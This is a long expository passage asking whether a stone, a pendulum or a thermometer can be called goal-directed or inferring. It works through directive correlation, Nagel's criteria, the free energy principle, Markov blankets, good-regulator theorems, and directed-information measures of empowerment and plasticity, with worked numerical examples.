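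An observer could propose an outcome, such as the stone being within five degrees of the air at nine in the evening. But with a time constant of two hours, only 5% of any initial difference at three remains by nine. A stone that was ten degrees too warm at three would be half a degree too warm at nine, which is still within the limit in the daily cycle described earlier. Mismatched pairs therefore also lead to the outcome, so the third condition fails.

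If the observer checks after five minutes instead, the same stone is still 9.6 degrees too warm and exceeds the limit, while a stone that matched at three minutes is still within it. All three conditions then hold, but only because the chosen outcome is the same match a few minutes later. Directive correlation excludes the stone only if G has to be something other than the match itself. Taylor's question about who picks the goal applies here too, as it does to the "good set" that an observer chooses in the work of Virgo and colleagues.

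Even requiring a separate outcome does not exclude every passive object. The steel rod of a clock pendulum lengthens in warm air, which slows the clock by about half a second a day for each degree. Some clockmakers therefore hang a jar of mercury at the bottom of the rod. The mercury expands upwards as the rod expands downwards, and the right amount keeps the duration of each swing almost constant. Here C is a change in air temperature, E is the length of the rod, R is the height of the mercury, and G is a next swing of exactly one second. The pendulum approximately meets all three conditions, although it has no more effect on the weather than the stone does. The clockmaker's purpose explains why the two expansions cancel, but the definition does not take into account how an arrangement came about.

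### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel began with two signs of a goal-directed system. It can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and it compensates for disturbances within limits. His standard example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it.

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the difficulty with these signs the equilibrium problem. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. A damped pendulum comes back to rest after a gust of wind. Nagel himself conceded that almost every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, which would make the term useless for telling such processes apart.

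He therefore added a requirement, adapted from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing the behaviour be independent of one another. Within certain limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others at that moment. In a pendulum, the displacement and the force that corrects it fail this test. If m is the mass of the bob, g the strength of gravity and θ the angle from vertical, the force along the arc is

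F = −mg sin θ

The restoring force on a one-kilogram bob held ten degrees from the vertical is 1.7 newtons, and no other value is possible at that angle. The stone seems to fail in the same way, because in a given wind its temperature difference from the air determines the heat flow. By contrast, no law of nature connects the water content of blood with the rate at which a kidney removes water, so a different kidney could respond differently to the same blood.

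The requirement is hard to state so that it excludes the right systems. If it means that at least two independent variables affect the behaviour, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since the local temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it requires two independent restoring forces, Bedau's example of a pendulum with a magnet under its steel bob qualifies. If it requires the restoring force to be independent of the disturbance, it excludes the blood system as well, because in a healthy animal the correction has to depend on the disturbance.

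In response to criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield, Nagel answered that the dependence must come from how the system is put together and not from laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's steam supply. When the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

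Bedau's main objection is that the marble's balance between disturbance and correction also depends on the bowl's structure, because the marble no longer returns if the sides of the bowl are sliced off. He also argues that extra complexity does not give a system a goal, using the example of a pendulum with a waterfall powering its magnet and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controlling its length.

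This objection shows that independence is not a complete test. A more promising difference between the marble and the engine is the source of the correcting energy. The marble rolls back using the energy that pushed it up the side of the bowl, but when a heavy load slows the engine, the energy that restores its speed comes from the boiler. Adding to Nagel's test a requirement that the correcting energy come from something other than the disturbance would exclude the marble, the pendulum and the evening stone, which cools by giving off the excess heat itself. It would also exclude the soaring bird again whenever the bird uses a gust to correct that gust's effect.

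The biologist Ernst Mayr held that goal-directed behaviour requires an evolved program, such as instructions in DNA, which stones and pendulums lack. He thought feedback only improves a process's precision. According to Okasha, Nagel replied that observers judge behaviour to be goal-directed without seeing any program. Okasha rejects this argument because how people recognise a goal is separate from what makes something goal-directed. Nagel also thought that Mayr could not consistently exclude automatic physical processes while including the workings of a clock, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had classed as not purposeful.

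Bedau proposes that value is at least part of what the marble lacks. If a marble in a bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, or as a person's tool for checking whether a surface is stable, it would become part of a goal-directed system without moving any differently. By this standard, a recording thermometer that a farmer reads differs from an unread one because it serves the farmer's interests. The proposal fits these cases, but value alone cannot be enough, since rain benefits a plant without aiming to.

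All these arguments test definitions against confident judgements about marbles, clocks and tadpoles. Okasha doubts that such judgements track an objective natural kind, partly because biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed". If he is right, some of the disputed cases may have no correct answer.

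## Why can a driven stone or pendulum be described as inferring its surroundings?

An observer can describe a driven stone as inferring the air temperature because the stone's temperature carries information about the air's, and the mathematics of inference requires little more. Definitions of purpose from the 1940s and 1950s concerned what an object does, whereas more recent theories concern how its internal state relates to its surroundings. Several of these theories apply to a stone almost as readily as to an animal.

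### The free energy principle

The best known of these theories is the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as an account of the brain and later extended to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sets out its central claim that the internal states of such a system change as if the system were performing approximate Bayesian inference about its surroundings. Bayesian inference means revising probabilities in light of evidence.

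The principle divides the world into four sets of states. For a single cell, the internal states are those of its interior and the external states are those of the fluid around it. Between them lie sensory states, such as those of the membrane, and active states, such as those of the protein filaments that change the cell's shape. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, write the rates of change as

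dη/dt = f_η(η, s, a) + noise

ds/dt = f_s(η, s, a) + noise

da/dt = f_a(s, a, μ) + noise

dμ/dt = f_μ(s, a, μ) + noise

Here η denotes the external states, s the sensory states, a the active states and μ the internal states. Because μ is missing from the first two lines and η from the last two, the internal and external states can influence each other only through s and a. These two sets form a Markov blanket, which means that, given the blanket's history, the history of the internal states provides no further information about the external states.

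Each history of the blanket has a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over what happened outside. If different blanket histories have different most likely internal histories, each of those internal histories corresponds to one of these distributions. Friston and his co-workers call that distribution the system's "belief", a technical term that doesn't imply awareness.

Variational free energy measures how good a belief is. Leaving out the active states, it is

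F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief q is from the distribution that Bayes' theorem gives for the current sensory reading. It is zero when the two are equal. The second term is the "surprise" of the reading, which is large when the reading is improbable.

Suppose that a sensor reads "cold" only 20% of the time, and that after such a reading the air is 90% likely to be cold. The surprise of that reading is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. A belief that warm and cold air are equally likely adds a divergence of 0.51, for a total of 2.12. Changing the belief to a 90% chance of cold air removes the divergence, but the surprise remains as long as the sensor reads "cold". A thermostat can reduce the surprise to 0.22 by turning on the heating until the sensor reads "warm". The stone can't change its surroundings in this way,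 so at most it can reduce the divergence.

Friston and colleagues ask whether this account explains a system's internal dynamics or only describes them. They answer that we can only say it "looks as if" the inside of the system is inferring the outside.

### Two pendulums on one beam

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) applies the principle to two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam. The beam is the Markov blanket between them, and the pendulums would not synchronise if someone held it still. Once they swing in step, their mutual information is high, so the state of one pendulum is enough to infer the state of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore say that the pendulums infer each other and that each is a generative model of the other, meaning a model of how hidden causes produce observations. They call this "mere active inference".

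The pendulums of two clocks on a shared beam influence each other, but the argument from mutual information doesn't require this. Suppose someone records the beam's motion after the clocks have fallen into step, then removes one clock and uses a powerful motor to move the beam in the same way. If the remaining clock starts in the same state as when the recording began, it receives the same pushes and swings in the same way. It therefore matches the recorded swings of the absent clock just as well as before, although it no longer affects the beam.

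Mutual information is also symmetric, so by the same reasoning the weather would be inferring the stone's temperature. High mutual information shows that an observer who knows one state could infer something about the other, but it doesn't show that the stone or the weather is inferring anything.

Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the clocks are not autonomous, since they hold that autonomy requires "adaptive active inference". An adaptive system models the outcomes of its possible future actions and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy. An animal beside a fast river, for example, needs to predict what would happen if it jumped in, because finding out by trial might kill it. If pendulums were adaptive and could jump from beam to beam, they would search for beams whose slight movements revealed other pendulums. Kirchhoff and colleagues add that the ultimate aim of an adaptive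 system is to become like the clocks, in a world so predictable that nothing remains to decide. Their example is the sea squirt, which consumes its own brain after settling in a suitable place.

This distinction excludes the stone and the pendulum, since neither compares possible actions, and probably the thermostat too. But mutual information can't be the evidence for adaptive inference, because it is just as high for the clocks. Calling the clocks' synchrony inference therefore doesn't help distinguish them from an animal.

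### Inert particles

Friston and colleagues deal with passive objects more directly. They call anything with internal states and a suitable blanket a "particle", whatever its size, and they call a particle without active states "inert". The recording thermometer is nearly inert. Its sensing element supplies the sensory state and its pen supplies the internal state, and the pen has practically no effect on the element. Removing the active states leaves three equations, and the equation for the internal states becomes that of a generalised Bayesian filter. This filter extends the Kalman-Bucy filter, which engineers use to estimate a changing quantity from noisy readings.

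Friston and colleagues nevertheless restrict any claim about mind to active particles. Their reason is that the interior of an inert particle cannot influence its blanket, so nothing an outsider can observe depends on whether the interior minimises free energy. They give the interior of a black hole as an example, and say that the restriction rules out panpsychism, the view that all matter has some form of mind.

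The argument suits a black hole better than a recording thermometer, because anyone can see the thermometer's pen. A defender could reply that light reflected from the pen lets the interior influence the outside, so a visible thermometer is not strictly inert. On that view, lighting the room would turn the thermometer into an active particle, even though its pen would move exactly as it did in the dark.

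An inert particle is not necessarily a one-way driven system. It can affect its surroundings through its sensory states, which appear in the equation for the external states. For example, the thermometer that cooled 2 g of hot water by more than 11 °C did so mainly through its sensing element, and its pen could have been inert in this sense the whole time.

An ordinary stone, however, may have active states. Suppose it has an outer shell, a middle shell and a core, and that heat passes only between adjacent layers and between the outer shell and the air. The outer shell then fits the equation for sensory states, the middle shell the one for active states, and the core the one for internal states. Read literally, the definition seems to make the stone an active particle, even outdoors, where it has almost no effect on the air. This is because a state can count as active based on which states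 influence which, even if it doesn't noticeably change the surroundings.

Friston and colleagues do not treat every active particle as an agent, and suggest that "strange" particles may describe agents better. A strange particle's active states influence its interior only through its sensory states, so an observer can read the interior as inferring the particle's own actions. The three-shell stone is not strange, because its middle shell heats the core directly.

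### The stone as an optimal filter

The stone's cooling law shows how little the filter description requires. Let x be the air temperature over a whole district, measured from its mean. As before, it follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, and its correlation with its own past decays at a rate a = 1/6 per hour. The stone touches only the local air, whose temperature z also includes rapid fluctuations:

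dx/dt = −ax + w

z = x + v

Both w and v are white noise, meaning their values at different times are unrelated. The noise w, of strength q, keeps the district's temperature changing, and v, of strength r, disturbs the local reading.

The Kalman-Bucy filter gives the estimate m of x that has the smallest mean squared error, given all past readings:

dm/dt = −am + K(z − m)

The first term moves the estimate back towards the mean, as the air itself tends to move. The second corrects the estimate in proportion to its difference from the latest reading. The factor K, called the gain, settles at the positive value for which

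K² + 2aK = q/r

Noisier readings make r larger and the gain smaller.

The stone obeys dy/dt = b(z − y), where b is one over its time constant, or 1/2 per hour. If m = (K/b)y, the stone's equation becomes

dm/dt = −bm + Kz

Collecting the terms of the filter equation gives

dm/dt = −(a + K)m + Kz

The two are identical if a + K = b, so the gain must be 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 per hour, and the noise ratio q/r must be 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9 per hour squared. The best estimate of the district's temperature is two thirds of the stone's deviation from the mean.

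If the district's air temperature has a standard deviation of 4 °C, the error of this estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.8 °C. When the stone is 3 °C above the mean, an observer can say it "believes" the air is 2 °C above the mean, give or take 2.8 °C. No other estimate from the past readings would have a smaller mean squared error.

The same steps work for any stone that responds faster than the driver forgets, which means any b greater than a. The gain is b − a, and the required noise ratio is

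q/r = b² − a²

A pebble with a half-hour time constant is the optimal filter for the same weather if the ratio is about 4, which requires readings with about one eighteenth of the noise. The boulder with an 18-hour time constant would need a negative gain, so no noise level makes it optimal for this driver. An observer could still pair it with a slower driver, such as a temperature that drifts over several days.

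A gently swinging pendulum has a similar interpretation. Let its damping be c, in the units used earlier. Suppose the torque on it equals the velocity of a hidden oscillator plus white noise. The hidden oscillator has the same natural frequency but a smaller damping d, and random kicks keep it moving. If the ratio of kick strength to noise strength is c² − d², the pendulum's velocity multiplied by c − d is the optimal estimate of the hidden velocity. The observer can choose any d between zero and c.

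It is easy to describe the stone as inferring its surroundings because the observer can choose the noise to fit the object. Testing whether the stone is a good filter would require measuring the noise independently. For the stone to be the best filter with the numbers above, the local fluctuations would need a standard deviation of 4.9 °C even after averaging over an hour, which is more than the variation in the district's air temperature. In an ordinary field, the fluctuations left after averaging would be far smaller, so the stone responds much too slowly to be the best filter.

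The stone also does not adjust its gain as a filter should. A stronger wind makes heat cross the surface faster, which raises the stone's gain. If the wind also made the readings noisier, a well-designed filter would lower its gain. The stone matches the filter equation only because of the observer's choice of q and r. A thermometer would match it by design if its maker measured the noise and chose the damping to suit.

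### Is the blanket part of the object?

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the literature on the free energy principle confuses a statistical model with the system it describes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl originally developed Markov blankets as a tool for diagrams of statistical dependence. A "Pearl blanket" is a set of variables in such a diagram. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that results about the diagram establish nothing about a physical boundary without further assumptions, and that most of the argument then depends on those assumptions.

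Bruineberg and colleagues discuss a simulation in which Friston found a blanket around a cluster of particles in a "primordial soup". He treated the eight most densely connected particles as internal and worked outwards from them. He counted only electrochemical connections, though the particles also exerted Newtonian forces on each other, and Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for that choice. They also show that, in a simple network, labelling a different variable as internal produces a different blanket. The stone's three shells have the same weakness, since nothing in the rock marks where one shell ends.

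Bruineberg and colleagues criticise Kirchhoff and colleagues for moving from a boundary "in a statistical sense" to a rudimentary agent that gathers evidence for its own existence. They say the 2018 paper never explains what a statistical boundary is. This gap matters for the clocks because the conclusion that they infer each other depends on treating the beam as the relevant kind of boundary.

The Watt governor is a harder case than the stone because it does control something. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts how the philosopher Tim van Gelder used it in 1995 as an example of a system that works without representations. A computer doing the same job would first measure the flywheel's speed, whereas the governor's arms respond to it directly. The paper suggests that people resist calling the position of the arms a representation because every interaction in the device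 is "forceful", which could also be said of the heat that enters the stone.

Bruineberg and colleagues briefly discuss the governor as a device that an observer can describe as performing inference. In reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment, but it does not have a model that it uses to make inferences. A brain may have one, and according to the commentary, this hypothesis is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions. By that standard, the stone has no model, because the filter equation predicts nothing about the stone's temperature that the cooling law does not.

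Other critics question the mathematics. In 2020, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai pointed out that restricting which parts influence each other does not guarantee a Markov blanket. In the thermometer, for example, suppose the air temperature has a correlation time of six minutes, and the sensing element follows the air, and the pen follows the element, each with a time constant of two minutes. The air affects the pen only through the element. But if the pen reads lower than the element, the element has probably been warming, so the air is probably warmer than the element. At any given element temperature, the correlation between air and pen is therefore about −0.65, whereas a Markov blanket requires it to be zero.

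Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, agree that neither condition implies the other. They say the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and acknowledge that early versions did not state this assumption. They also accept that a system's "belief" can differ from the correct Bayesian one by any amount, and treat this as the difference between exact and approximate inference.

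On those terms, the principle excludes the thermometer. The 2022 version includes it again because it uses the blanket's whole history instead of its present state. Once the element's whole history is known, reading the pen adds no information about the air. This change fixes the mathematics, but it also means the principle again covers passive objects.

### Does good regulation require a model?

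Millidge and colleagues trace part of the free energy principle to a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In the theorem, a regulator is a model if its state is a function of the state of the system it regulates.

Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition counts far too many things as models. He imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the putter's angle. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's location, because a constant counts as a function of any variable, but the angle obviously doesn't model that location.

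Control theorists later proved stricter results under the name "internal model principle". In the version Thobani discusses, the controller must meet two conditions to count as containing a model. Its next state must depend only on its present state, and each state of the outside process must correspond to a different state of the controller. A stone in the daily cycle meets both if its state consists of its temperature and that temperature's rate of change. This pair is different at every time of day, and its present value determines the next for as long as the cycle continues.

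Thobani's example is a bicycle's suspension spring, and he again takes the length and the change in length together. On suitably regular terrain, the spring satisfies the definition, but only because the ground keeps compressing it. Nobody could predict the terrain ahead from the spring alone. The stone has the same limitation. In a cellar at constant temperature, it would stop following the daily cycle and settle at the cellar's temperature, whereas a wound clock would keep time there.

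Being able to run without the outside process is still not enough. Thobani describes a rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. The first wave leaves the rock either up the beach or on the seabed, and the rock's regular radioactive emissions serve as a clock. Its position and clock together determine the height of every later wave. A mathematician can make the rock satisfy the definition by grouping its states according to the wave that occurs at the same time. But to predict a wave from the rock, someone would need an endless list of which states belong to which group, or would have to look at the waves first.

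Thobani concludes that a real model has to make predictions that an agent can use. This criterion correctly excludes the rock, but it makes models unsuitable for defining agency, because one would have to identify the agent before identifying the model.

By contrast, Virgo and colleagues allow every good regulator a model, but one that an observer supplies. Their theorem starts from the set of joint states that the agent and its environment never leave. The agent's "belief" in a given state consists of all the environmental states that are paired with that state in this set. They prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and reading, the new belief still includes every environmental state that a careful reasoner would consider possible.

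A stone with a time constant of two hours stays within 5 °C of the air temperature as long as that temperature never changes faster than 2.5 °C an hour. In the daily cycle used earlier, the fastest change is about 2.1 °C an hour, so the condition holds. When the stone is at 15 °C, its "belief" is that the air is between 10 °C and 20 °C. When it warms to 17 °C, the range becomes 12 °C to 22 °C. This description is mathematically valid, but it only restates the assumption that the two temperatures stay close.

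Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open without changing its own state, so its belief never changes either, and they see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues eliminate suspects and who is closely "intertwined" with the surroundings through feedback. The stone falls between these cases because its belief changes continually and stays roughly correct, but the stone has no noticeable effect on the air. A changing belief is therefore not enough to show that a system is involved with its surroundings in the way the detective is.

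In their view, the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system. The stone's temperature stays within five degrees of the air's, whether or not an observer chooses to call that temperature a belief.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a similar argument about goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, which is mainly about AI systems. One of their examples uses a measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this measure, a mouse has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its moves. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a "cheese-craving stone". The stone cannot move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour.

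Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the measure may already handle this case, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. The same result would rule out warm weather as a goal for the stone in the field. It is less clear whether it would rule out the goal of matching the air's temperature. The stone's temperature affects how close the match is, so the answer depends on whether the modeller counts that temperature as a decision. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim that such a measure captures how well a system fits a chosen formal model, not an objective property of the system.

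They add that observers can always describe a goal more or less finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and observers cannot tell which from one run through the maze. Researchers face the same difficulty when they look inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the networks' raw weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against looking for goals inside a system, since other methods might succeed, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of classifier may explain the failure.

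Rajcic and Søgaard's argument still allows some descriptions to be better than others. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful when researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend simulations that show how behaviour changes under different constraints. A simple physical test of the same kind is to open a window near a stone and a thermostat and compare how they respond.

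## Can the direction of influence separate a tracker from an agent?

Because mutual information is symmetric, researchers have divided it into two parts, one for each direction of influence. For a stone in a field, all the information should run from the weather to the stone. For an agent, some should also run from its actions to what it later observes. The division works well if researchers can vary the system's output and watch what follows. If they have only a record of its normal behaviour, the division can miss real influence and suggest influence where there is none.

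### Directed information and transfer entropy

The information theorist James Massey introduced directed information in 1990. Take two sequences, X₁…Xₙ and Y₁…Yₙ, in which each Xᵢ comes just before Yᵢ. At each step, count the bits that X's values so far provide about Yᵢ, beyond what Y's own past provides. Directed information is the total:

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the opposite direction, only earlier values of Y count, because Yᵢ comes after Xᵢ:

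I(Y → X) = Σᵢ I(Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁ ; Xᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ₋₁)

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, restate a conservation law that connects the two:

I(X ; Y) = I(X → Y) + I(Y → X)

It holds because we can read the record in the order X₁, Y₁, X₂, Y₂ and so on, and add up how much the other sequence's past helps predict each new value, beyond what its own sequence's past provides. This sum counts all the information the sequences share exactly once.

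Suppose a driver emits a fair random bit at each step, and a system copies each bit one step later. The system's first output is always 0, because it has nothing to copy yet. Over ten steps, its other nine outputs match the driver's first nine bits, so the two sequences share 9 bits of information. Earlier outputs don't help predict these nine, but the driver's previous bit determines each one, so each adds one bit to the directed information from driver to system. The system's outputs don't help predict the driver's next bit, so the directed information from system to driver is zero.

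In 2000, Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced a related quantity called transfer entropy. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives its simplest form:

T(Y → X) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ)

H is uncertainty in bits, so the formula measures how much Y's present value improves a forecast of X based on X's own present value. The same review describes transfer entropy as a nonlinear version of Granger causality, a test from economics of whether one series helps forecast another. In the copying example, transfer entropy is 1 bit per step from driver to system and zero in the other direction.

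Schreiber wanted to improve on the common use of time-delayed mutual information, which cannot separate exchanged information from the effects of a shared history or a shared input. For example, the stone's temperature carries information about later weather, which could look like influence on the air. In the random weather described earlier, however, the stone's temperature adds nothing to a prediction of the air temperature once the present air temperature is known, so the transfer entropy from stone to air is zero. With hourly readings, the transfer entropy from air to stone is about 0.77 bits.

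### Empowerment and plasticity

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment as the most information that a sequence of n actions could carry to the observation that follows it:

E = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Oₙ)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Suppose that 90% of the time, a lamp ends up in the state a person selects with its switch. Her empowerment over the lamp is 0.53 bits per use of the switch, even if she never touches the switch. Capdepuy (2011) later allowed each action to depend on earlier observations and replaced mutual information with directed information.

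Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the maximum directed information from an agent's observations to its actions over a chosen set of environments. The garden sprinkler on a timer has no plasticity, because nothing it could observe would change when it waters the lawn. They also generalise Massey's directed information, which requires both sequences to start at the beginning and have the same length. Their version can measure, for example, how much one morning's observations affect the following afternoon's actions.

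Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In their framework, an agent is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation. Nothing else distinguishes the two, so swapping the labels turns one into the other. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so the same information measures both her influence on him and how much his play responds to hers.

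A pure tracker has plasticity without empowerment. In the copying example, the system has 9 bits of plasticity over the ten steps and no empowerment, while the driver has 9 bits of empowerment and no plasticity. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By that criterion, neither the copying system nor the sprinkler is an agent.

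To apply the proposal to a stone, we must first choose what counts as its action. The stone has no effector, so its temperature is the only obvious candidate. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how much observations influence an agent's internal state. By that measure, the stone has plasticity even though it performs no action.

Requiring both quantities to be above zero is also a weak condition. Suppose changes in the stone's temperature shift the reading of a nearby air thermometer by about 0.001 °C, while other disturbances shift it by about 1 °C. The stone's empowerment is then ½ log₂(1 + 10⁻⁶), or about 0.7 millionths of a bit per reading, which is still above zero. The thermometer in a thimbleful of hot water passes by a wider margin, because it noticeably cools the water it measures. The proposal therefore needs a threshold that excludes the stone, but one low enough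 to admit weak agents may also admit the thermometer in the water.

It also follows that an agent has zero plasticity in any deterministic environment. A pendulum driven by a perfectly regular motor has none, even though the motor keeps it moving. Abel and colleagues explain that such an environment could not have turned out differently, so there are no alternatives for the agent to respond to. If someone changed the motor's speed at random, the same pendulum would have plasticity.

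The conservation law also creates a trade-off. If an agent and its environment exchange one-bit signals for n steps, the two directions together carry at most n bits of directed information. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the lamp changes at random, which maximises the mouse's plasticity. At the other end, the lever fully controls the lamp, which maximises the mouse's empowerment.

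Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, examine what happens when an agent maximises plasticity and nothing else. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Theirs is

V(s, a) = max E[ log( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γV(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the last state and action, and s′ and a′ are the next ones. The policy π gives the probability of each action, q is that probability averaged over the possible next states, and γ is the discount factor. The average of the logarithm is the information the next action carries about the next state. Lucas and Precup prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges on a single solution, and that a policy without randomness can achieve it.

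In Lucas and Precup's smallest test, with two states and two actions, the best policy always takes one action in the first state and the other action in the second. Its actions record the state, as a thermometer's pen records the temperature. The policy reaches about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero bits of empowerment. In a larger test, the agent can enter a room where it fully controls its movement or a noisy room where every action leads to a random square, and it goes to the noisy room. Maximising plasticity therefore makes the agent behave much like a tracker. Lucas and Precup call the work preliminary. They also note that policies with the same value can differ in total plasticity, so their equation does not fully match the definition by Abel and colleagues.

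In one of the two states of the small test, the action completely determines the next state, yet the measured empowerment is zero. This is because Lucas and Precup calculate empowerment for the policy the agent actually follows, which always takes the same action in that state. A record of the agent's behaviour therefore never includes the result of the alternative.

### What a record of behaviour can miss

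In a variant of the copying example, the system strongly influences the driver, but this influence can't be detected from any record of the system's behaviour. The driver's first bit is a fair coin toss, and each later bit is the system's latest output, flipped with probability 0.1. The system still copies the driver's previous bit exactly.

Over ten steps, the driver and system sequences share about 4.75 bits. All of this is directed information from driver to system, and the directed information in the other direction is zero. The system's output is a good predictor of the driver's next bit, but it is an exact copy of the driver's previous bit, so it adds nothing to a forecast that already uses the driver's past.

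A driver can also ignore the system and flip its own previous bit with probability 0.1. If the system copies this driver, the record has exactly the same statistics as before, so no analysis of such records can distinguish the two arrangements, however long the records are.

An experimenter can tell a tracker from an agent by disconnecting the system's input and setting its output with coin tosses. If the driver responds to the output, its next bit matches the output 90% of the time, and the two share 0.53 bits per step. If the driver ignores the output, they share no information. Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, is also 0.53 bits when the driver responds, because it is a maximum over possible outputs, including those the system would never produce by itself.

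An observer could detect a less accurate system's influence without an experiment. If the system miscopied one bit in ten, its errors would be independent of the driver's past but would affect the driver's next bit. The directed information from system to driver would then be about 0.21 bits per step, still well below 0.53 bits because most outputs would remain predictable from the driver's past.

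The opposite mistake occurs with two stones under one sun, which warm and cool together although neither influences the other. Transfer entropy does not always correct this mistake. Suppose a pebble with a time constant of half an hour and a stone with a time constant of two hours lie at opposite ends of a field, in the same randomly varying air temperature. The pebble responds sooner, so its temperature helps to predict the stone's. With hourly readings, the transfer entropy from pebble to stone is about 0.49 bits, yet heating only the pebble would not change the stone's temperature.

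*Information Flows?* (2015) discusses the general problem that transfer entropy can be above zero without direct influence. One remedy is causation entropy, which also accounts for the past of a third series. In the field, including the air temperature reduces the pebble's apparent influence to zero. But this remedy requires measurements of the common cause.

A stone can appear to influence the weather, because in the regular daily cycle its temperature indicates whether the air is warming or cooling. For readings at random times of day, the simplest form of transfer entropy from stone to air is therefore one bit. Using two successive air readings reduces this to zero. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) accepts transfer entropy as a definition of information transfer "from a predictive or computational perspective". That qualification matters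 here because the stone's temperature helps predict the air's without affecting it.

A driver can also influence a system that doesn't track it. Suppose a system outputs 1 if the driver's bit differs from its own last output, and 0 otherwise. If the system's first output is random, its next output is statistically independent of the driver's bit. But the driver's bit and the system's last output together determine the next output, and transfer entropy from the driver is 1 bit per step. *Information Flows?* questions whether this kind of influence is a flow of information, since neither the driver nor the system's last output supplies the bit alone.

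### Predictability in a double pendulum and a trained agent

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a different measure, which they call bi-predictability. Three of the five authors work at the company Semarx Research, and the paper also proposes a monitoring system based on the measure. For a system that takes no actions, with present state S and next state S′, it is

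P = I(S ; S′) / (H(S) + H(S′))

The highest possible value is 0.5, when each state completely determines the other. For a system with an action A, the formula becomes

P = I(S, A ; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

Hafez and colleagues simulated an undriven double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. It scored about 0.48 across two batches of 300 runs. Trained AI agents controlling a simulated two-legged runner scored 0.33. The researchers interpret the gap as an effect of agency, since actions add possibilities that make the interaction less predictable.

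The formula accounts for much of this difference. Suppose S, A and S′ each have one bit of entropy, and S and A together determine S′. The score is 1/3, even though the next state is perfectly predictable, because the action adds a bit to the denominator. Passive systems can also score low. A system that copies a driver whose bit flips with probability 0.1 scores 0.27, and one that copies fair random bits scores zero. A low score is therefore not evidence of agency, and the undriven double pendulum provides little evidence about driven systems.

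Hafez and colleagues do not define agency by this score. They require choice, meaning that the state does not fully determine the action, and effect, meaning that the action helps to predict the next state beyond what the present state does:

H(A | S) > 0

I(A ; S′ | S) > 0

The paper adds a diagnostic condition that forward uncertainty, H(S′ | S, A), differs from backward uncertainty, H(S, A | S′). Forward minus backward uncertainty equals H(S′) − H(S, A). In a steady state, S and S′ have the same entropy, so this reduces to −H(A | S), and the condition only repeats the requirement of choice. This reduction also explains why the difference was close to zero for the double pendulum, which has no action variable, and negative, at −0.56, for the trained agents.

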